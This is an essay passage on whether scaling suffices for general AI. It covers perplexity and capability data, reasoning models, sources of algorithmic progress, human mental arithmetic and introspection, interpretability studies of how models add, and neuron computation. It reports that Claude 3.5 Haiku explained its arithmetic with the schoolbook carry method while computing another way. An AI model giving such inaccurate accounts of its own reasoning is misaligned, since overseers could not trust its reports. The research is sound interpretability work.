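A perplexity of 2.14 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.14 equally likely tokens. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. If OpenAI had used base-2 logarithms, the three perplexities would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69.

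These differences look small compared with the differences in ability. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that the abilities would appear at these values, and doesn't know which ones will appear between 0.68 and 0.7. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, and said that nobody on Earth predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

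### Weaknesses of the metric

Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses of perplexity scores that Pachocki concedes. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, such as chain of thought, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

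The last weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. On OpenAI's code, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but less than a fifth if it were 0.1. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as models approach the floor, but smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

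The choice of test data also raises problems. Pachocki concedes that scores on code are a poor guide to the overall capability of early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Newer models were also trained more heavily on code, so their scores may exaggerate general progress. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out sample is small, as OpenAI admits.

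OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when the model is no worse. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the curve could understate progress after GPT-4.

Companies can compare scores when they use the same test and tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code and reported 0.819. But Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that has learned a common mistake will predict it well wherever people repeat it.

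Even if the score were reliable, the cause of the mathematics results would be uncertain. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity and mathematical ability both improve over time, as does nearly everything else about these models. Much of the skill of the model at 0.76 may have come from later training.

### What reasoning models added

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The trained model is still the same kind of network and uses the same operations.

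Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account, gives the numbers. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

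| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss differently, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but no extra training for reasoning, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, a smaller gain than either reasoning model made.

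Tests of longer tasks show the same pattern. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of programming task a model can complete, measured by the time it takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 reached about 6 hours, half of METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Task length grew about ninetyfold in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although according to Mowshowitz there was "little difference in pretraining" between the two models.

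Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The change of tokenizer makes this less certain, but it can't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 if they share a base model, as their nearly identical losses suggest. METR's figures are also rough. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and the tasks are better defined and easier to check than most office work.

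The gains from reinforcement learning are hard to separate from the gains from longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning changes the weights once, through trial and error, while a longer chain of thought uses more computation on every question. The training also teaches a model to use a longer chain well, so each makes the other more useful. Jones measured the trade-off between training and search in the board game Hex, but scores for o1 and o3 combine the two contributions.

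Reinforcement learning can also be scaled. Microsoft AI (2026) used it to train its model MAI-Thinking-1 on problems in science, mathematics and programming, and reports "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same number of points to the score. Microsoft did not train the model to imitate a stronger one, so imitation cannot explain the gains. But the returns diminish steeply, as they do in pretraining.

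### Capability at a fixed perplexity

Vladimir Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their base models predict text equally well. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined 19 reasoning models with weights that anyone can download. They appeared between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of each base model on recent text, with a correction for different tokenizers, and then fitted a straight-line formula:

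capability index = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly improvement that perplexity does not explain, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and miscellaneous documents, which partly answers the objection to OpenAI's use of code.

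About half of the progress in these models therefore came from changes that perplexity does not measure. The effect of release date includes reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but also any tuning of models towards the benchmarks. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the strongest closed models. The other half of the progress cannot be attributed to scale alone, because better data and better designs also lower perplexity.

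### Computation, data and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues attribute the past decade's growth in "effective compute" to three trends. Each year, better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth, though their share would be about 58% under a more recent estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year.

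According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

For comparison, leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than about five times GPT-4's training computation, and some used far less. A fivefold increase along the Chinchilla curve would have cut the avoidable error by only about a fifth.

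Anthropic may be unusual, because it believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to its long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly to automated research.

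Genewein and colleagues use "algorithmic progress" to mean any reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, so it includes better training data as well as new algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

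If this holds at larger scales, much of what people call algorithmic progress did not come from changes to the network itself. But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan mentions, and some improvements help only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example involving a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The design might save 10% at 10²⁰ operations but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵, so small experiments would greatly underestimate its benefit.

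Such improvements also make it impossible to divide progress cleanly between computation and algorithms. In Davidson's example, a developer who enlarges a model and adopts the new design gains more than the two changes would bring separately. Whether to attribute the extra gain to computation or to algorithms is a matter of convention. The same problem arises in comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

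Computation also helps researchers find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. Similarly, gwern argues that researchers find good designs by trial and error and need a lot of computation for failed runs. On that view, a company might need enormous computing power to discover a training method that then takes little to run. The world's supply of AI computation has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

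### Why both camps claim the record

Optimists can point to the progress made with one family of methods. METR's time horizon estimate rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 1,400 times as long. Throughout, developers used neural networks trained by gradient descent, whose arithmetic is nearly all matrix multiplication. Reinforcement learning and long chains of thought are also general methods that exploit computation, which is consistent with Sutton's lesson.

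Sceptics can point out that enlarging GPT-3 alone would not have produced this record. Developers also had to find new training stages and better data, and let models work through problems in writing. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, a fixed architecture and more resources should have been enough. Byrnes's reply to the Bitter Lesson seems right here, because a general method still needed the right data and the right kind of training.

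GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to a test of scaling up pretraining alone, and it disappointed many people. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI probably thought the model was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 then used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, unlike earlier GPT models. Some commentators took this to mean that scaling had ended.

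The capability figures support a less dramatic explanation, that pretraining had become a poor investment for a time. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning offered larger gains for the money. Chips were also scarce. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that continuing the old pattern would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments and to serve users. The fall in loss during 2026 shows that pretraining had not reached a ceiling.

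Position 1 on Byrnes's list looks wrong as a forecast of how AGI will arrive, since developers keep changing the recipe. An unchanged network might still work in principle, because nobody has run that test. The record fits positions 2 and 3 well. Whether it also supports position 4 depends on whether training by trial and error counts as a tweak or a substantive change. It doesn't support position 5, because none of the measured gains required key steps outside the usual toolkit, but AGI might still require some.

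### Marcus's reading and a reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a much harsher conclusion in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*. He treats two companies' troubles as failed experiments in "pure scaling". Meta spent heavily and produced a model that Marcus calls "good but not great". Elon Musk said that xAI was "not built right first time around" and had to be rebuilt from its foundations. Marcus wants researchers to turn to explicit models of the world and to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols by rules.

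These cases are not controlled experiments. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, attributes Meta's results to dysfunction and constant changes of leadership. By its count, five companies could afford to develop a leading model, but only OpenAI and Anthropic were getting good results for their money. All five use the same general kind of neural network. If that approach had hit a limit, the leaders should have stalled too, but the capability index for Anthropic's released models rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Musk's remark was also about how the company was built, which does not necessarily mean that its networks were the wrong kind.

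Part of Marcus's claim holds despite this reply. Meta and xAI had plenty of chips and money but still trailed the leaders, which is consistent with Kaplan's view that computation matters less than how developers use it. But the leaders were ahead because they were more skilled at training neural networks, so their lead does not support the case for the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus recommends.

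## Does difficulty with mental matrix arithmetic say anything about the brain?

The record of scaling covers only what networks have done so far. The 2020 discussion of Byrnes's post also looked for evidence in people, because they are the one known case of general intelligence. Part of the discussion drew on the common experience that multiplying even small matrices in one's head is very hard.

### The exchange

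Byrnes claimed that neural networks can do some kinds of information processing only with "an exorbitant performance penalty". The reader who bet that the first AGI would contain a GPT-like module replied that humans can't do this processing without such a penalty either. The reader suggested that either humans on their own are not general intelligences, or these kinds of processing don't matter for general intelligence.

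Byrnes rejected the premise and asked how the reader had concluded that humans can't do these things. Much of the post had argued that the neocortex processes information differently from a neural network, so a task that is inefficient for a network might be efficient for a brain.

The reader found multiplying even tiny matrices mentally much harder than driving a car or telling whether a picture shows a dog, and pencil and paper helped enormously. Since driving and recognizing a dog take far more computation, the reader inferred that people are very inefficient at matrix multiplication. The reader was in the top few percentiles for calculation, so the difficulty wasn't due to poor arithmetic.

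Byrnes then saw that there had been a misunderstanding. Byrnes wanted to know whether the algorithms behind human intelligence can be built from operations like matrix multiplication, and didn't think people's difficulty doing matrix arithmetic in their heads was evidence either way, because "we don't have low-level access to our own brains". GPT-3 would presumably also do badly if asked to simulate a self-attention layer, although it is largely made of such layers.

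The reader then also admitted to a misunderstanding. Byrnes had given "matrix multiplications, ReLUs, etc." as examples of what networks do, but the reader had perhaps taken them as examples of what networks do poorly. On that reading, the comparison with people was fair, because both networks and people do poorly at simple arithmetic. Byrnes edited the heading to make it clearer.

The choice of matrix multiplication was therefore more or less arbitrary. The reader needed a computation that people do badly, and sorting a long list would have worked just as well.

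### What human limits imply for machines

It is tempting to infer from the difficulty that the brain does not run on matrix multiplication. Byrnes's reply deals with this inference, but the reader never actually drew it. The reader's own argument was about machines, and it is stronger:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People cannot run certain algorithms efficiently.
3. So a machine can be generally intelligent without running those algorithms efficiently.

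The logic is sound, but "run" can mean two things. A person can deliberately follow an algorithm's steps, as in long division, or the brain's circuits can carry out an algorithm natively, whether or not the person is aware of it. The reader's experience with matrices concerns deliberate calculation, while Byrnes's claim was about what the brain does natively. If the brain natively searches through combinations of generative models, people are already efficient at an algorithm that networks may lack, and the second premise is false for that algorithm.

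Byrnes gave the example of hearing someone say "I have a banana blanket". The listener spends a couple of seconds finding an interpretation that fits both the phrase and everything else they believe. A blanket with pictures of bananas fits better than one made of banana peel. People do this without effort and without knowing how. Language models also handle such phrases easily, so if the brain has a special algorithm for them, networks have learned a workable substitute, at least for common concepts.

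The reader's argument does work against algorithms whose results people cannot get quickly, either consciously or unconsciously. Nobody can sort a million numbers in a few seconds or examine thousands of chess positions before each move, so general intelligence doesn't require either. Byrnes could accept this, and he doubted that human planning works much like tree search.

Whether the brain has a special native algorithm for hard thinking remained in dispute. The reader thought people clearly do arithmetic and formal logic "the dumb way", but wasn't sure about planning and working out causes. Human planning might resemble a huge Transformer that has learned something like tree search. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone, which shows that a network can learn this kind of planning, but not that human brains did.

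### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how much the difficulty of mental matrix arithmetic should change anyone's mind about the brain. Let H be the hypothesis that the brain's basic operation is a weighted sum, and E the observation that people find mental matrix arithmetic hard. In terms of odds:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last factor is the odds before considering the observation. The factor before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

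Suppose someone starts out 60% confident in H, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The table assumes that difficulty with mental matrix arithmetic is 99% likely if the brain doesn't use weighted sums, and shows how the person's confidence changes for several estimates of how likely the difficulty is if the brain does use them. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Chance of difficulty if the brain computes weighted sums | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in H afterwards |
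|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.99 | 59.8% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 57.7% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 43.1% |
| 16.5% | 0.17 | 20.0% |

To go from 60% to 20%, one would have to believe that a brain made of weighted sums had about a five in six chance of making people good at mental matrix arithmetic. There is little reason to believe this. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, and the person has to remember the eight original numbers and the finished results throughout, which strains memory however the neurons compute. Human ancestors also had no use for the skill, so there was no selection pressure to connect any such arithmetic in the brain to conscious thought.

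GPT-3 shows that a system can run on an operation it cannot perform on request. Its weights shape its activations, but the network does not receive them as input, so it cannot look them up and write them down. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) explains the distinction with a term from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in memory, while a program with "reflection" can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Inferring the brain's basic operation from trouble with mental arithmetic assumes that the brain has this kind of reflection.

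A current language model can multiply small matrices by writing out the steps, as a student can with a pencil. But it performs billions of multiplications for each digit it writes, which is the layered imitation that Byrnes described for tree search. This overhead arises even though the hardware already multiplies matrices directly, so a large overhead is not evidence that the hardware lacks an operation.

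Other observations would move the odds more. Suppose people could multiply large matrices at a glance. Under the first row's assumptions, that would be 2% likely under H and 1% likely otherwise, a ratio of 2, so confidence would rise from 60% to 75%. Recordings of how neurons combine their inputs would be more useful. If a close fit to weighted sums were 80% likely under H and 20% likely otherwise, finding one would raise confidence from 60% to about 86%.

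Behaviour can also be evidence about the brain when it doesn't depend on people's insight into their own brains. For instance, the digit-recognising program in Byrnes's post seems to make mistakes similar to people's. Shared mistakes are more likely if people and the program work in a similar way, so they would be evidence about the brain's algorithm, but not about its basic operation.

### Moravec's paradox and the mental abacus

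The reader called the difficulty a case of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes two versions. The first, probably closer to what Moravec meant in the 1980s, is that reasoning takes little computation, while perception and movement take an enormous amount. The second, which people usually have in mind now, is that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for computers, and vice versa.

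The popular version of Moravec's paradox faces serious objections. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of predictions of imminent superintelligence, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it empirically. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and cannot predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI.

The reader's observation depends only on the older version, and only for a couple of tasks. An image network needs at least millions of multiplications to recognise a dog, whereas multiplying two 3×3 matrices takes 27. Yet people find recognising the dog easier. Felt effort is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a task needs. This supports the reader's claim that people do deliberate arithmetic very inefficiently, but it weakens any inference from felt effort to what the neurons are doing.

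The reader also mentioned the mental abacus, a method in which trained people calculate by moving the beads of an imagined abacus. On the Japanese version, each column stands for one digit and has one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. To add 59 to 36, a user can add 5 to the tens column, which gives 86. The ones column has no room for 9 more, so the user adds 1 to the tens and takes 1 from the ones, which gives 95.

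The reader interprets this method as borrowing the brain's ability to control fine movements in three-dimensional space. The reader thought it was the best available training for mental arithmetic, but that it still carries a huge penalty. If such training makes arithmetic easier, it does so without changing the basic operation of the person's neurons. How hard a calculation feels must then depend partly on how well the method fits the person's existing abilities, which is another reason not to infer the basic operation from the difficulty.

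### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists have long had reasons to distrust people's accounts of their own thinking. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. They also cite work from 1997 showing that people's sense of how well they have memorised something can come from shallow cues such as familiarity, rather than from access to the memory itself.

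According to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), many orthodox accounts hold that people have direct and privileged access to their own mental states. Others, among which it counts Nisbett and Wilson's, hold that people work out their own mental states in much the same way as they work out other people's. Even on the orthodox view, introspection would reveal little about the brain's computations, because the direct access is to states such as beliefs and sensations. A person can know directly that they believe something without knowing what their neurons computed to produce the belief.

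### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a language model's explanation of its answer with its internal activity, which is much harder to do with a person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers looked for patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, called features, and traced how these influence one another as the model produces an answer.

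The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated the answer, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The answer had to be near 92 and end in 5, so it was 95.

When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn its actual method directly, without such hints.

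Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools. The comparison with people is also limited, because someone who deliberately carries a 1 is aware of doing so and can report it correctly. The closer parallel is a step that people do automatically, such as knowing that 6 and 9 make 15.

Another model adds in a way that is even less like the schoolbook method. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* examines Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Llama represents a number as positions on several circles, each of which records the remainder after dividing by a different number. It then adds the remainders separately. For 36 + 59, this gives:

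- dividing by 2: 0 + 1 = 1
- dividing by 5: 1 + 4 = 5, which leaves 0
- dividing by 10: 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves 5
- dividing by 100: 36 + 59 = 95

The researchers at Goodfire think the larger circles are imprecise, so the smaller ones help to tell neighbouring numbers apart. The model uses the same mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The researchers could change the month in the answer by altering the positions on the circles, although they had to exaggerate them to many times their natural size.

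Llama's algorithm for addition uses circles and is built from a more basic operation, matrix multiplication. Knowing about either one would not reveal the other. The same would be true of a brain, so even a perfectly accurate report of how someone adds would not reveal what operation their neurons perform.

Carrying does play a part in how some models add. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained probes to read carries from a model's activations as it wrote out a sum, and traced most wrong digits to wrong carries. For example, in 478 + 356, losing the carry from the ones column would turn 834 into 824. A model's description of carrying may therefore match its computation, but we can't tell from the description alone.

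### Experiments on model introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, later tested whether models have any access to their own internal states by changing a model's activations and checking whether it could report the change. To isolate the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for text in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

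Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before it had written anything that could have revealed the change. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time.

In another test, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's previous answer. The model normally described the word as an accident, but when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, it accepted the word as intended. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text. But Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

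Singh and colleagues doubt that detecting injected concepts shows real self-monitoring. A model might detect only that something is unusual, without representing that its activations have changed. To test this, they added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone editing its activations. Four open-weight models often misclassified this as an injection, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those might do better.

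They also re-examined a test in which a model has stored one fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and reads a prompt that contradicts it. The model had to predict how strongly its own activations favoured the stored fact, choosing from three levels. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, got 48% right. A simple classifier got 57% right using only the model's initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", so success on this test does not require access to internal states.

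Other experiments are more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond), and that this ability emerges without specific training but does not transfer easily between models or tasks. Singh and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Plunkett and others trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models could report those weights accurately, though they may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing the decision as they made it.

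*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed and any such ability narrow and unreliable. Even the positive results concern concepts, tendencies and the factors in a decision. None of these experiments found that a model could read out a weight matrix or replay the arithmetic of one of its layers, the kind of access Byrnes assumed GPT-3 lacked.

Studies of animals have run into the same problem. Some animals behave as if they can tell when they are uncertain, but sceptics have explained that behaviour without assuming that the animals monitor themselves. According to Singh and colleagues, researchers made progress only when they combined behavioural evidence with brain recordings.

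## What the brain computes and how it learns

Neuroscientists can record from neurons or simulate them in detail to check how closely a neuron's output follows a weighted sum of its inputs, so they don't have to rely on introspection. How neurons change their connections is a separate question, because two systems can compute in the same way but learn differently.

### The neuron as a weighted sum

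A neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses, most of them on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. When the voltage at the cell body gets high enough, the neuron sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The standard model reduces this to one line:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Each x is the activity of one input neuron, each w is the strength of its synapse (negative if it inhibits), b sets the threshold, and f is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. In a group of neurons that share the same inputs, each neuron has its own list of weights. These lists are the rows of a matrix W, and the group's activity is f(Wx + b), which is also the formula for a layer of an artificial network. If the standard model is right, brain tissue multiplies a matrix by a vector whenever it is active.

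The model fits many recordings well. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) described neurons from several brain regions and species with models that capture how a neuron depends on each input separately and assume nothing about combinations of inputs. These models are equivalent to artificial neurons with a logistic function, the σ in an LSTM's gates, and they explained most of the variability in activity. This should raise confidence in weighted sums, though the unexplained variability leaves room for other computations.

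Recordings from living mice are harder to interpret. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026) found that the signal from an isolated synaptic input faded almost completely before reaching the cell body, while several inputs together had a measurable effect. The combined effect could be the sum of many tiny ones, or the inputs could amplify one another on the way, which the standard model doesn't allow.

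Such departures matter for AGI only if networks would struggle to reproduce them. If a fixed number of artificial units can imitate a neuron, the brain just has a different way of doing something networks can do. A missing primitive would be an operation that intelligence depends on and that networks can imitate only with an impractical amount of resources. Byrnes suspected that tree search was such an operation.

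### XOR in a dendrite

The standard neuron cannot compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The neuron fires when w₁x + w₂y exceeds a threshold θ. For it to fire when either input alone is 1, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. For it not to fire when both inputs are 0, θ must be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the neuron fires when both inputs are 1. Early artificial networks failed at XOR for this reason, and researchers solved the problem by adding layers, as *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts.

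Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a way for a single human neuron to compute XOR, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. They used cortex that surgeons had removed from epilepsy and tumour patients, and placed electrodes on the cell body and a dendrite of the same neuron. Some dendrites produced calcium-driven spikes that nobody had described before. These spikes were largest when the injected current just reached the threshold, and shrank as the current increased. In 12 dendrites, spike size fell exponentially, with an average decay constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. At twice the threshold current, a spike would therefore be about 8% of its full size.

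The XOR result comes from a computer model based on these recordings. In the model, either of two groups of 25 synapses could trigger a dendritic spike alone, but activating both together weakened the spike. In the tissue, the researchers saw stronger dendritic current make the cell body fire less in 4 of 12 suitable cells. According to the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, who led the work, said that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species and that information is missing on how they work when the whole brain is active.

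Timing may also limit the effect. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated three human neurons with this kind of dendritic spike. The cells behaved like XOR gates when each synapse fired at its own random times, but not when all the synapses in a pathway fired at once.

A neuron whose dendrites compute XOR is more powerful than one artificial unit, but three ReLU units and a sum can also compute XOR. Together, the three ReLUs produce a tent-shaped function that is 0 at 0, 1 at 1 and 0 at 2, so applying it to x + y gives the XOR of binary inputs x and y.

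### Imitating a whole neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate a neuron. The first neuron tested was the integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when the total reaches a threshold. One artificial unit was enough to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs, with 8,000 weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each of the previous 80 milliseconds.

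They then simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with its full tree of dendrites. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate it. A convolutional network, which reused the same weights at every moment in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, the network assigns a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, reports that five to eight layers are needed. In most cases that meant about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

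Much of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor. The current through this receptor depends on the local voltage, so active synapses can strengthen the effect of their neighbours. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough, according to *Paper of the month* from ELSC, the brain research centre where they work.

The number of layers is an unreliable measure of what a neuron does. London told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between layers and complexity is not obvious, and that a single, enormously wide layer might eventually work. Grace Lindsay, another neuroscientist, pointed out that the study compares one model with another, and that a real neuron might be more complex than the simulated one. But the seven-layer network was larger than necessary. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports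 that performance had almost levelled off at four layers, and that the seven-layer version had 9.2 million parameters.

A better-chosen design needs far fewer parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) used a few thousand to match the spikes of the same kind of simulated neuron. According to *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), the 2023 design keeps several memory values that fade at different speeds, and at each step a small network with one hidden layer combines them with the new input. A plain weighted sum over several thousand synapses would have about as many parameters.

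Estimates for the whole brain depend heavily on the choice of imitator. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each needed its own 9.2 million parameters, the total would be about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, or some 50,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has. With 3,000 parameters each, it would be about 5 × 10¹³, or 17 times as many. These figures are crude, because most cortical neurons are not layer 5 pyramidal cells. In either case, the neuron's complexity affects how large a network must be, and every imitator in these experiments used weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions.

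Idan Segev, one of the researchers, wants to replace each unit in today's AI networks with a small deep network. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta that it is an open question whether this has any computational advantage.

### Multiplication, timing and feedback

Some neurons also multiply their inputs. The best direct evidence comes from T4 neurons in the fruit fly, which respond to bright edges moving in a particular direction. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded from these cells and the cells that feed them in living flies. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* describes the proposed mechanism:

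1. In the dark, an input cell called Mi9 holds open channels in the T4 cell's membrane, and current leaks out through them.
2. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches Mi9 first and quiets it. The channels close, which raises the T4 cell's electrical resistance.
3. The edge then reaches two other input cells, which excite the T4 cell. Voltage is current times resistance, so the same excitation now has a larger effect.

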